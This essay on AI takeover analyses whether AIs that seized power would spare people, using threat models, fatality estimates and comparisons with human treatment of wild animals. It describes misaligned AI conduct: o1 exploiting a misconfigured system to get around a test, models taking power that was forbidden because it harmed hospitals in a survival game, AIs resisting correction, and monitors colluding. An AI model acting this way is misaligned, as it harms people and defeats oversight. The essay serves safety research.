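The French businessman Bernard Arnault had a fortune of roughly $170 billion, and the same share of that is $77. He wouldn't miss $77, but he won't send it to a stranger who points this out. Even if he gave away his whole fortune at random, $77 at a time, he could pay for only about 2.2 billion things, and there are far more things than that he could spend it on.

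The comparison with Arnault applies only to an AI with no interest in people. Arnault spends money on things he likes, and an AI that liked people could keep them alive even with far fewer resources than the solar system has. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts. That is about five millionths of the sunlight reaching Earth, though growing their food on ordinary farms takes far more sunlight.

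An AI might also settle for a few gigawatts of power and leave the Sun alone. Yudkowsky doubts that every AI would, because companies make more money from AIs that persist with hard problems. His example is a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text. The program had failed to start, so o1 searched the network, found a misconfigured control system, and used it to start the program with a command that revealed the text.

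An AI's persistence with a puzzle is weak evidence that it would want all the sunlight it could get. But if a hundred AIs were content with a little sunlight and one wanted more, that one could take the remaining sunlight unless the others stopped it. Yudkowsky adds that even a lazy AI might build a hard-working one to save itself effort.

### Why a little care might be enough

Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) argues that an indifferent AI would burn living things for fuel as well as take the sunlight. By his rough recollection, burning all the life on a square metre of land releases about ten times the energy the land gets from sunlight in a day. He also thinks an AI might kill people to stop them building a rival superintelligence, though it could probably police them with little effort instead.

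In a reply to the post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase the AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. In his estimate, most of that gain comes from speed and very little from the fuel. An AI that built factories as fast as it could would wreck the climate, while one that kept Earth livable might finish about a month later.

Christiano pointed out that humanity would happily spend more than a trillionth of the world's income, or about $100 a year, on all sorts of aims, including being kind to fictional characters. If AIs had even one such weak preference for keeping people alive, it would outweigh what they could gain by killing them. He still thought there was about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions, mainly because AIs might fight one another or kill people to win control.

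Christiano and Soares both accept that an AI that didn't care about people at all could kill everyone for resources. Christiano thinks this is one of the less likely ways for people to die, since minds tend to have messy preferences and there are many ways an AI could come to care slightly about its creators. Soares thinks making an AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as giving it human values in full. He also suspects an AI with a slight fondness for something like humans might replace people with a version it liked better.

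### Why slight care may not bring even a slight share

A shopper who likes pears just 1% more than apples will buy only pears if the two cost the same and she never tires of pears.

An AI could treat people in the same way. Suppose again that AI has made resources five times as productive in human hands. In Mohseni's model, if κ, the AI's output per unit of resources, is 100, giving people a first small amount of resources reduces the AI's output by twenty times as many units as it adds to human well-being. An AI that gave its own output and human well-being equal weight (α = 0.5) would keep everything. It would give people resources only if α were above 0.95.

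What happens to people without leverage depends on what the AI cares about. A reader of Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 essay on deaths from an AI takeover imagined an AI for which each human death counts as −1, a star used by people as +10 and a star used by the AI as +1,000. This AI would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid killing 8 billion people. But it would never let people use a star that it could use itself, so they would get only what they needed to live. An AI that cared slightly about people could therefore spare their lives and still leave them far worse off than they were before AI.

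### Why the first years would be the most expensive

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that sparing people would probably delay the AIs' industrial growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The delay would lose them less than a billionth of the resources they could ever reach, because most of those resources are in other galaxies, and setting out a month late makes little difference to a journey of millions of years.

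But the AIs would start with one planet, and people already use a good deal of it.

| What the AIs give up | Share |
|---|---|
| The sunlight that reaches Earth, out of all the Sun's light | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A month's delay, out of everything they could ever reach | Less than 10⁻⁹ |
| A month's delay, if their resources double every year | 5.6% |
| The land people need with industrial farming, out of all land | 8% |

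The 5.6% matters most if AIs are competing. Suppose two AIs are equally strong and double their resources every year, but one pauses for a month to protect people. It will then stay 5.6% smaller than its rival, which could decide a close war. Christiano thought this kind of conflict was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A few days' head start could gain one AI a much larger share, even though it would gain the AIs almost nothing as a group.

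An impatient AI would also lose more by delaying. If it valued resources next year at half as much as resources now, waiting a month would reduce their value to it by 5.6%, even with no rivals. Greenblatt notes that such an AI would have less reason to seize power in the first place and more reason to accept a deal. He also considers an AI that cares slightly but never gets round to acting on it, as people often neglect small tasks they mean to do.

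An AI might therefore care enough to spare people once it owned a galaxy, but not while it was confined to Earth, and people would have to survive that first period. The AI could give up less during that time by moving people into shelters, and Greenblatt thinks one that cared slightly might let its industry boil the oceans while they lived there. It could give up even less, perhaps a trillionth of its eventual resources, by scanning people's brains and running them as software. Greenblatt counts this as death for anyone who wouldn't have accepted it after thinking it over.

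### How many people might die

Greenblatt guesses that if AIs turned against their developers' intentions and seized power, about half of the people alive at the time would die, and that there would be a 25% chance that everyone would die. He considers three causes of these deaths.

| Cause | Chance that everyone dies | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
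| Seizing and keeping power | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| AIs that want to kill or drastically alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

The 25% and 8% include the cases where everyone dies. The figures for seizing power assume that industrial growth hasn't already killed everyone.

His estimate for industrial growth starts with an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight reason to keep people alive. He then allows a 20% chance that a slight reason isn't enough, because of competition, impatience or neglect. That leaves

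0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68,

or roughly a 70% chance that slight care saves people from the AIs' industry. He also sees a 30% chance that the AIs care much more, giving people's survival over a thousandth of the weight in their decisions. This improves people's chances a little, as does the possibility that the AIs don't want to grow quickly.

AIs might kill almost nobody or most of humanity to gain control. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill more people, because they would find it harder to be sure of winning otherwise. Failed attempts to take control could also kill many. But AIs might need human allies for a while, and so avoid killing people. An AI-run society that already controlled the power stations and factories would have less need to kill anyone to gain control, so industrial growth would be the greater danger.

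He thinks AIs are unlikely to want people dead for its own sake. But because people feature so heavily in AI training, an AI might pick up strange preferences about them and try to change them so drastically that he would count it as killing them.

Greenblatt describes these as low-effort notes on a very speculative subject, and the result depends heavily on the 85% chance that an AI would care at least slightly about people. The reader who imagined trading stars for lives put that chance at no more than 10% to 15%, because people who could make an AI care about them properly would probably have prevented the takeover too. At 12%, the chance that slight care saves people from industrial growth falls from 68% to about 10%.

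Part of the 85% comes from the idea that AIs might spare people because someone else would reward them for it. An AI might expect to meet aliens who would trade for living humans or for scans of their brains. It might also suspect that it was in a simulation run by someone who wanted to see how it treated the weak. Some writers add acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other would want because they expect the other to reason the same way. Greenblatt thinks that a few such benefactors could be enough because keeping people alive would take so few resources. Soares finds these ideas fairly implausible, though he doesn't rule them out, and others ask why distant strangers would use their resources on humans rather than on the many other things they could want. People today can do little to make any of this more likely.

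### How much care a good life would take

Greenblatt and Christiano mainly ask whether people would survive. Living as well as before AI would take more resources than surviving, so AIs would have to care more about people to provide them. The AIs' capability doesn't affect whether trade could keep people above the pre-AI baseline, but it greatly affects whether AIs would choose to provide for them.

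In the running example, people need 20% of all resources (x_h = 0.2) to get back to their old well-being of 0.63, which Mohseni writes as b_H. An AI that lets them have this share gives up 0.2κ units of its own output. It gives human well-being a weight of α and its own output a weight of 1 − α, so it comes out ahead only if

α × 0.63 > (1 − α) × 0.2κ.

In general, the AI's care must be greater than

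κx_h ÷ (κx_h + b_H).

| AI output per unit of resources (κ) | People need 20% | People need 1% | People need a billionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.00000002 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.0000002 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.94 | 0.000002 |

As the last column shows, Mohseni and Christiano have different shares of resources in mind, which helps to explain why Mohseni calls for almost perfect care while Christiano thinks a trace might be enough. A billionth of what the AIs will eventually own might support everyone very comfortably, but a billionth of Earth's land is about 15 hectares.

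These figures are minimums. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, α must be about 0.85 at κ = 10 and 0.98 at κ = 100 when people need 20%. The exact numbers depend on the model's units for output and well-being, so an α of 0.97 doesn't correspond to any particular strength of feeling. Mohseni relies only on the trend that the required care approaches 1 as the AIs become more capable.

The required care, α, would stay moderate if people's needs shrank as fast as AI output grew. If κ rose from 10 to 100 and x_h fell from 0.2 to 0.02, α would still be 0.76. The required care would also stay moderate if the AI's goal could be fully satisfied. An AI whose score could never exceed 1, however much it produced, would lose at most 0.2 by giving people a fifth of the resources, so an α of about 0.24 could be enough.

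In some of Mohseni's trials, independence, exposure and the AIs' bargaining power were all high. The typical care required in those trials was 0.98 if the AIs' goals grew with their capability and 0.51 if they didn't.

An AI might also learn to care about something that only roughly tracks human welfare, such as how satisfied people say they are. If this measure reflects half of any real change in welfare, an AI with α = 0.97 would treat people as if its α were 0.94. At κ = 100, that is too low for the AI to spare people if they need 20% of the resources.

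People may want to be able to correct the AI as well as live comfortably. In Mohseni's model, an AI that cares too little about people will resist correction even if its goal is easy to satisfy. Suppose control has a weight of 0.2 in people's well-being, and the AI has already achieved nearly everything it wants. If full control gives people a 20% chance of correcting the AI, the AI will accept it only if the weight it gives people's well-being (α) is at least 0.5. If the chance is 80%, α must be at least 0.8. Better oversight therefore requires a more caring AI, unless people can impose it by force.

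### Whether caring AIs would last

An AI-run society might start with 99% of its resources owned by AIs that each leave a fifth of their income to people, and 1% owned by AIs that leave nothing. If they all reinvest what they keep, the uncaring AIs reinvest 100 units for every 80 that the caring AIs reinvest from the same income, so their holdings grow by 25% a year relative to the others'. After about 21 years they would own half of everything, even if no caring AI had changed its mind.

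Penalties could stop uncaring AIs from spreading. Mohseni shows that uncaring AIs spread if the average penalty is smaller than the share of resources that caring AIs give up. If monitors catch half of the uncaring AIs and take 30% of the resources of those they catch, the average penalty is 15%. This is less than the 20% that caring AIs give up, so the uncaring AIs still spread. If the monitors take 50%, the average penalty is 25% and the uncaring AIs die out. A penalty could be a fine, a loss of customers, or the developer retiring the model.

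The monitors may be AIs too, and uncaring ones might not report each other. Suppose caring costs an AI 20% of its income, and monitors in a fully caring society would catch 90% of offenders and take half of what each one owns. Suppose also that monitors catch fewer offenders as uncaring AIs replace caring ones. Caring AIs then outcompete uncaring ones only if the uncaring share starts below about 56%. If caring costs 40% of income, that threshold falls to 11%.

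Mohseni also simulated the transition to independent AI on a scale from 0 to 1, starting with 80% of the AIs at α = 0.99 or higher. When the mix of AIs stayed fixed, average human well-being fell below the pre-AI baseline once the transition reached 0.75. When uncaring AIs could spread quickly, it fell below the baseline at 0.29.

Several AIs that care about people can also each rely on the others to support people. Each would prefer that the others give, so the one that cares most gives first and the rest hold back. Its wealth then shrinks relative to theirs until it can no longer support all people by itself. One very kind AI would therefore not be enough, although a tax on every AI could prevent the problem if the AIs had a way to enforce it.

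Selection against AIs that care about people is a much smaller threat when caring takes little of their income. If it took a billionth of an AI's income each year, uncaring AIs would need over 4 billion years to grow from 1% of the total to half. But if caring takes as much in the early years on Earth as it appears to, selection against it would be strongest when people were most in danger.

### What current models do

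Researchers have begun to measure how much weight AI models give to human welfare. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) tested whether models would take people's electricity to survive. Four copies of a model tried to last 13 turns, each using one unit of power a turn. Each copy could draw on a shared battery or take 10 units at once from a grid. The researchers told the copies that the grid supplied hospitals and homes and that using it was forbidden because it harmed people.

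The 11 models behaved very differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small version of Gemini 1.5 almost never used the grid, even when about to run out of power. Other models used it up to 36 times in a game, including games where every copy started with enough power to survive. Scarcity made nearly half the models behave worse. When power was scarce, all four copies could have survived by taking 2.5 units each from the battery, but they hardly ever shared power.

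These models are now well out of date, and they may have treated the exercise as a game. The variation is still informative, because all of the companies had tried to make their models helpful and safe. An AI-run society made up of many different models could contain some that would cut off a hospital to get power they didn't need.

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave AI models a sum to divide with another party who had no say. Most of the models split it evenly, and their choices showed a stronger aversion to unequal outcomes than people's do in similar experiments. But the models chose more selfishly when the researchers hid the social setting, so their generosity may depend on recognising a situation where people expect it.

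Other researchers have asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a life or receiving $1 million, and used the answers to estimate how much of one outcome a model would trade for another. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) tested whether these exchange rates stay the same when the model is doing a particular task. Five models compared 50 outcomes, either when asked plainly or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

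The models' broad priorities hardly changed between tasks, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another did. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. The value of a human life in money nearly doubled from one task to another. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a single death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings. A single figure for how much a model cares about people could therefore be wrong by a factor of two or more when the model's task changes.

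A model may also state a preference and not act on it. In Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models made consistent choices about which lives to save and which policies to fund. The researchers then gave them tasks such as essay writing and translation, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was the best. In 51.2% of comparisons, close to chance, judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for an outcome the model had ranked highly. Urging the models to try hard raised the figure to 76.8%.

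However, the models did produce worse work when winning would fund something obviously harmful. Judges preferred that work to work done with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time. In Mohseni's model, care means what an AI reliably does, so this aversion to harm is better evidence of care than the models' rankings of whose lives to save, which did not affect what they did.

None of these tests could distinguish an AI that gave human survival a billionth of the weight in its decisions from one that gave it none, though Christiano thinks this difference might decide whether people live. The models also had no chance to take over an economy. Yudkowsky similarly argues that a friend may seem to have no wish to rule the universe only because nobody has ever offered him the chance.

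AIs might also care more about each other than about people. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested five models in seven settings where they worked with other AIs, and found that the models often showed consideration for those AIs. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most, and was the most likely to support an AI that expressed distress and to give AIs a way out of the experiments it designed. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also more considerate towards AIs from their own model family than towards others. This consideration could make AIs easier to work with, but it could also help AIs with harmful goals cooperate against people.

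## What human treatment of wild animals shows

In 1751 the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among us, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us regret mistreating them. He thought we would owe them "gentle usage" but not justice. They would have to give up whatever we wanted, so they couldn't own anything, and only our compassion would restrain us.

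Hume believed that people keep rules of justice and property because the rules are useful. A group that can take what it likes without suffering for it has no use for them, so he expected no such rules between us and rational creatures too weak to resist us. Many philosophers would reply that a rational being deserves justice however weak it is. But Hume's argument may still predict how the strong behave. He wrote that Europeans had thought themselves so superior to the Native peoples of America that they stopped treating them justly or even humanely.

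Hume thought animals were plainly in the same position as his imagined creatures. Humans, the stronger species, control the land, water and food that wild animals need, and the animals can't negotiate for a larger share. People would be in much the same position in an AI-run society that neither needed nor feared them. We can't infer from this what AIs would want, but we do have a long record of how one strong species has treated others that had no say.

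Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the best-known version of the comparison in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In a passage quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he writes that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human line about ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have no future "beyond that which we deign to allow". His "gorilla problem" is whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell attributes our power over other species to our intelligence, and asks how we could keep power forever over machines more powerful than ourselves.

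People have power over wild animals because they have weapons and fences and can act in large groups, as well as because they are intelligent. Intelligence alone wouldn't be enough, since an unarmed person would lose a fight with a gorilla. An AI-run society would have all of these advantages too.

### How wild animals have fared

Wild mammals make up 5% of the weight of the world's mammals, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). People make up 36%, and livestock and pets 59%. The world's dogs weigh about as much as all the wild mammals on land.

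*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about as much in 1850 as people and their domesticated mammals combined, or roughly 200 million tonnes, though the historical data are limited. People and their domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. The Weizmann Institute, where the research team is based, puts the current weight of wild mammals at 60 million tonnes.

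The total weight of land mammals has grown about ninefold in 100,000 years, because people cleared land, made fertiliser and bred more productive crops. Over the same period, the weight of wild land mammals fell from about 120 million tonnes to little more than 20 million. This counts against the hope that a growing AI-run economy will leave plenty of room for everybody, since it could also grow enormously while people ended up with less than they have now.

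Most of the species that declined have survived. Stolte (2025), in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, describes a study by Kristen Saban and John Wiens of 912 species that died out in the past 500 years. Extinctions of plants, arthropods and land vertebrates peaked about a century ago and have since slowed, partly because people have worked to prevent them. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, found that less than 2% of mammal and bird genera (groups of closely related species) have disappeared since 1500. Of the plant and animal genera that disappeared, 76% lived only on islands, where rats, pigs and goats brought by people did much of the damage.

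The extinction rate is still far above normal. Biologists count extinctions per million species-years, so one extinction a year among a million species is a rate of 1. *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe* gives a natural rate of 0.1 to 1, and estimates of 150 to 260 for the past 500 years that allow for species that died out before anyone recorded them. Recorded extinctions alone give a much lower rate. Wiens and Saban list 989 extinct species, and about 163,000 species have been formally assessed. That works out at about 12 extinctions per million species-years, which is still at least twelve times the natural rate.

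More extinctions may follow. As of July 2026, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the Red List of threatened species, had assessed 175,909 species and classed more than 49,500 of them as threatened, according to ABC Color's *La actualización de la Lista Roja eleva a más de 49.500* (2026).

### Whales, bison, wolves and gorillas

People hunted whales for oil, meat and baleen, the springy plates in some whales' mouths. They had little use for the open ocean. From the 1940s, whaling nations set quotas in "blue whale units", with six sei whales equal to one blue whale. As the largest whales became scarce, whalers filled the quota with smaller ones. Down To Earth's *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery* reports that sei whale hunting peaked between the 1950s and 1970s.

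Most of this hunting stopped in the 1970s, and in 1982 the whaling commission voted to suspend it commercially worldwide. Campaigners had turned the public against whaling, and cheaper oils had already replaced whale oil in most products, so few countries had much to lose. The number of adult sei whales has since risen from about 15,000 to 45,000. The Straits Times' *Sei whales rebound, swine fever ravages Indonesian pigs* (2026) adds that this is still 50% to 70% below the 1956 level, which implies there were 90,000 to 150,000 then.

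People wanted both the hides of American bison and the land the animals lived on. Perhaps 30 million bison lived on the plains in 1800. Around 1871 tanners learned to turn bison hides into strong leather for machine belts, and commercial hunters killed millions of the animals within about a decade. Some army officers welcomed the slaughter because it deprived Native nations of food. By 1889 only about 1,000 bison were left.

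William Hornaday, a taxidermist, shot some of the last wild bison for a museum and then campaigned to save the species. In 1907 his American Bison Society sent 15 animals by rail from the Bronx Zoo to a reserve in Oklahoma. Some of today's bison also descend from small herds that ranchers had kept. There are now several hundred thousand bison, but most are livestock raised for meat. Farms and cattle still occupy most of the old range, and only 20,000 to 30,000 bison live in conservation herds.

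People mostly wanted to get rid of wolves. American ranchers lost sheep and cattle to them, and the government paid hunters to shoot, trap and poison the wolves. By the 1960s, wolves survived in the 48 contiguous states only in northern Minnesota and on an island in Lake Superior. Attitudes changed as more Americans lived in cities and fewer kept livestock. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973, and in 1995 and 1996 federal biologists released 31 Canadian wolves in Yellowstone National Park and 35 in Idaho. The wolves multiplied, ranchers complained, and in 2011 Congress removed federal protection from those in Idaho and Montana.

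Mountain gorillas live in two patches of forest on the borders of Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Farmers wanted the fertile land, and in the late 1960s Rwanda turned over roughly 40% of the gorillas' park to farms growing pyrethrum, a daisy used in insecticide. Poachers captured infants for zoos and killed gorillas for trophy heads, and gorillas also died in snares meant for antelope. By 1981 only about 250 were left in the larger of the two forests.

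More than 1,000 mountain gorillas now live across the two forests. Rangers follow many of the groups every day, and vets treat injured animals. Martha Robbins and colleagues reported in 2011 that gorillas monitored this closely had increased by about 4% a year, while those that rangers left alone had slowly declined. Tourists pay for much of this work. Rwanda charges each visitor $1,500 for an hour with a gorilla family, money that neighbouring farmland would not bring in. In a sense, the gorillas have something people need, but they can't withhold it to get better treatment.

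### What decided the outcomes

Whales could recover once people stopped killing them, because nobody wanted to farm the ocean, but bison and wolves returned only where people were willing to make room for them. Livestock production occupies more than a quarter of the world's land, according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*. *Extreme Wildlife Declines and Concurrent Increase in Livestock Numbers in Kenya* (2016) found that the numbers of 18 common wild species in Kenya's rangelands had fallen by an average of 68% since 1977, while sheep and goats had increased by 76%. Cattle had also declined, by 25%, so livestock didn't replace the wildlife one for one.

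Animals in places that nobody wants are safe only until people find a use for those places. Snails, mussels and other molluscs live around hot vents up to 5,000 metres deep in the sea. Scientists discovered many of these species only about ten years ago, and 125 of the 201 they have assessed are already at risk because of deep-sea mining, according to ABC Color.

People may not protect a wild animal that causes small losses overall if those losses fall on a few of them. Cecilia Di Bernardi and colleagues estimated in 2025 that wolves kill about 56,000 farm animals a year in the European Union, or roughly 0.02% of the total. That loss is trivial for Europe but can be disastrous for one shepherd. Similarly, an AI-run society as a whole might give up very little by sparing people, while the particular AIs that wanted their land might give up a lot.

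Public affection helped whales and gorillas, though it isn't always enough. The vaquita, a small porpoise found only in Mexico, is popular with conservationists, but fishers accidentally drown it in nets set for the totoaba, a fish whose swim bladder can sell for $10,000. Onda Cero's *Estos son los animales que podrían extinguirse este 2026* (2026) reports that fewer than ten vaquitas remain.

Affection can even harm the animals people like. After a video of the desert rain frog's odd squeak became popular, more people wanted one as a pet, which added to the threats the frog faces from diamond mining and energy projects. An AI that enjoyed human company might similarly take people from their homes.

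In most recoveries, somebody influential took the animals' side. The Arabian oryx, a white antelope, died out in the wild in 1972 after decades of hunting, but more than 1,200 adults now live there again. Gulf News' *Once extinct in the wild, the Arabian oryx is no longer classified* credits Sheikh Zayed, the founder of the United Arab Emirates, with starting the country's breeding programme. The account comes largely from an Abu Dhabi government agency, which has a strong incentive to praise him. Oman, Saudi Arabia and Israel also returned oryx to the wild. Still, the species probably could not have come back without patrons who had land and money.

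The four main cases are all recoveries, so they make the record look better than it is. Steller's sea cow, a huge relative of the manatee, went extinct within 27 years after Europeans discovered it in 1741. Sailors killed it for food, and nobody with any influence objected in time. An AI-run society might also come to value people only after it had done most of the damage.

### A species can recover while its members die

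Conservationists usually measure success by whether a species is likely to survive. The numbat, a small Australian marsupial, fell to about 300 animals after cats and foxes arrived. People controlled the predators and bred numbats in captivity, and there are now 2,000 to 3,000. The IUCN has moved it from "endangered" to "near threatened", although it occupies only 0.04% of its former range.

If people were left with 0.04% of the world's habitable land, they would have about 42,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Denmark. At today's yields and on a sparing diet, that land could support about 28 million people. Humanity would be in no immediate danger of extinction, but more than 99% of today's population could not live there.

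Greenspoon and colleagues estimate that the total weight of marine mammals has fallen by about 70% since the 1850s, while only about 2% of their species have died out. If AIs killed 70% of people, 5.7 billion would die, but with 2.5 billion left, the human species would be fairly safe by the standards people apply to whales.

Individual animals may have little protection even when their population is large. A hunter may legally shoot a wolf from a thriving pack, and a ranger who finds an elephant dying of thirst may decide not to interfere with a natural death. If AIs treated people as we treat protected animals, they might protect only enough people to keep the species going, rather than each person.

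### What wildlife management would mean for people

Wildlife managers' methods would be alarming if AIs applied them to people, even though the managers usually intend to help the animals, or at least to balance the animals' needs against those of farmers and hunters.

| Method | Use on animals | Use on people |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves | Rwanda protects the gorillas' forest but once gave up part of it for farming | People get land to live on, and AIs can redraw its borders |
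| Quotas | Whaling nations agreed how many whales they could kill | AIs limit how many people they kill, or how much energy people can use |
| Culling | Hunters shoot bison that wander out of Yellowstone | AIs kill people when the population passes a chosen number |
| Relocation | Biologists moved wolves from Canada to the United States | AIs move people without their consent |
| Breeding control | Zoos choose which oryx mate, and officials shoot contraceptive darts at wild horses | AIs decide who can have children |

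Yellowstone's bison are among the best protected in the world. In the winter of 2022–23, heavy snow drove many of them down into Montana, where ranchers feared they would infect cattle with brucellosis. People killed or removed about 1,500 of the roughly 6,000 bison, mostly by hunting. The herd soon recovered, so by the managers' standard the losses did no lasting harm.

Reserves can also hurt people who have little power. When Uganda made the gorilla forest at Bwindi a national park in 1991, it evicted the Batwa, who had long hunted and gathered food there. Most received no land in return. The officials may have sincerely cared about gorillas, but the Batwa had too little influence to make them compensate for the harm.

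AIs might be able to reduce the human population without force, by making housing expensive and other ways of life more attractive than raising children. If each couple had only one child, the population would halve every generation, falling from 8.2 billion to about 8 million in ten generations, or roughly 300 years. No one would have died early, and each couple might feel that they had chosen freely.

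### Has resistance by animals changed policy?

Animals cause problems for people, but people usually respond by killing them or fencing them out. In 1932 the Australian army sent soldiers with machine guns against emus that were eating wheat in Western Australia. The birds scattered, and the soldiers gave up after killing far fewer than they had hoped. The army's failure didn't help the emus, because farmers then got bounties for killing them and claimed about 57,000 in six months of 1934.

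Botswana banned sport hunting of elephants in 2014 and lifted the ban in 2019, partly because elephants were destroying crops and killing villagers. In 2022 a wolf in Germany killed a pony belonging to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The Commission later proposed weaker protection for wolves, and European governments agreed. Critics linked the proposal to the pony's death, though farmers had been asking for the change for years. In both cases, damage by animals seems to have made policy toward them harsher.

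The tsetse fly has been more effective. It carries a parasite that kills cattle, and for centuries it kept herders out of large parts of Africa, which left more room for wild animals. But it did this by making the land less useful to people, and where officials wanted the land badly enough, they sprayed insecticide or shot the wild animals that the flies fed on.

Schelling's account of threats helps to explain why animals get so little from fighting back. For a threat to work, the victim must know how to avoid the damage, and an emu can't offer to leave the wheat alone if farmers give it another field. People could make that kind of offer to AIs. An elephant that tramples one farm also can't warn the next farmer that she will trample his unless he leaves the herd a path to the river.

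### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Unlike other animals, people can speak, sign contracts and plan revenge years in advance. They can also testify about how AIs treat them, which could help any AIs inclined to take their side. People could argue their own case in court, while animals depend on others to speak for them, but an AI court could still decide that its laws protected only AIs. New York's highest court made a similar decision in 2022, when lawyers asked it to free Happy, an elephant in the Bronx Zoo, under a law against unlawful detention. The court refused by five votes to two, ruling that the law protected only human beings.

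The same abilities could lead AIs to control people more tightly than we control gorillas. Unlike gorillas, people might secretly build a weapon or a rival to the AIs, so a reserve for people would probably have much more surveillance than a gorilla park.

A bigger difference is that people are building the AIs. The gorillas' ancestors had no influence over what humans would care about, while people can test whether AIs care about them before giving AIs control of the economy.

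AIs would also lack some of our reasons for killing animals, since they wouldn't eat people or want their skins. In Central Africa, people ate about 1.1 million tonnes of wild meat in 2022. *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa* (2026) compares this with an estimated 2 million tonnes of mammals in the region's forests in 2000.

But AIs might also lack our reasons for conserving animals. People benefit from forests that hold water and insects that pollinate crops, whereas machines don't need to breathe or eat. Many people also feel sympathy for animals that have faces or families, or are obviously in pain, probably because humans evolved to care for children and companions. AIs may pick up a similar sympathy by learning from human writing, but this isn't guaranteed.

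People might also have fewer advocates in an AI-run society than wild animals have had among humans. Humans disagree about almost everything, so someone has usually objected when others were wiping out a species. A society made up of copies of one AI might contain no such dissenters, although if that AI cared about people, none of the copies would be hostile to them either.

### Would AIs want to conserve people?

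Because humans conserve nature, some people hope that AIs would look after humanity as part of the natural world. Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another part of the online material for their book. Their main objection is that AIs will probably end up with strange desires of their own, and that wanting to preserve the world one came from is just one peculiar human desire.

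They add that people's wish to preserve nature is inconsistent. People campaign to save pandas, but few noticed when the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out. Many would get rid of the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Others might keep the screwworm fly, whose larvae eat living animals, but alter it so that its victims felt less pain. An AI with a similar outlook might preserve people but remove what it disliked about them, perhaps their loneliness or their music.

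Human concern for wild animals is patchy, although it has spread well beyond pandas. The December 2026 Red List update, for example, included the first global assessment of freshwater molluscs, covering 5,586 species of clams, mussels and snails. It found 44% at risk of extinction, mainly from pollution and from farms taking too much water, so concern has not yet led to much protection. The possibility that AIs would alter people is harder to answer, because people already breed animals to suit themselves, and AIs could probably change people much more precisely.

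The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how people should approach minds unlike their own. In the first essay of his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, he argues briefly that AI is worth worrying about because advanced AIs would be like a second, more powerful species. He admits that this argument is far from conclusive, partly because people get to build this species. He also regrets how much it leaves out, including that meeting a new kind of mind could be a reason for wonder as well as fear.

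Carlsmith gives the example of the film-maker Craig Foster, who dived every day in a South African kelp forest and let a wild octopus get used to him. Eventually she reached out and touched his hand. Carlsmith admires this gentleness towards an animal so unlike us, and thinks some AIs may deserve the same care. He also notes that Foster had little to fear from the octopus.

Timothy Treadwell spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska, filming them and telling them he loved them, and he refused to put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures, but that didn't mean they felt any bond with him. AIs would understand people far better than a bear does, and could be much better at appearing friendly. Treating AIs gently may be right even though it doesn't ensure that they will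 treat people the same way.

### Domesticated animals and mitochondria

The animals that have become most numerous are the ones people control most closely. Cattle together now weigh more than all the world's people, while their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in Poland in 1627. Mohseni considers whether such partnerships show that a weak species can live with a strong one for a very long time. He argues that they last either because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one, or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction and sets the terms on which it is kept. In the second case, he writes, people would be the domesticated partner.

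Mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release most of the energy from food, are an extreme example. They descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Over time most of their genes moved into the cell's nucleus, so although our cells depend on them, they can no longer live or reproduce outside the cell. People who relied on AIs to know how to grow food and run power stations could end up in a similar position, even if the AIs still found them useful.

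Even a partnership this close can end. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to perform the one function it still needed them for. American farmers likewise gave up most of their draught horses once they had tractors.

A species can also be numerous while its members live miserably. Farmers have bred meat chickens to grow so fast that many go to slaughter at about six weeks old, though a chicken can live for years. Billions of these chickens exist because people want the meat, and the chickens would gain little from being even more useful to people.

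Pet dogs do much better, and many people would probably accept an AI-run society that treated them as kindly as a good owner treats a dog. The dog has food, company and a vet, and may be happier than a wolf. But its owner decides where it lives, whether it has puppies and when to have it put down.

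## How to keep leverage and notice its loss

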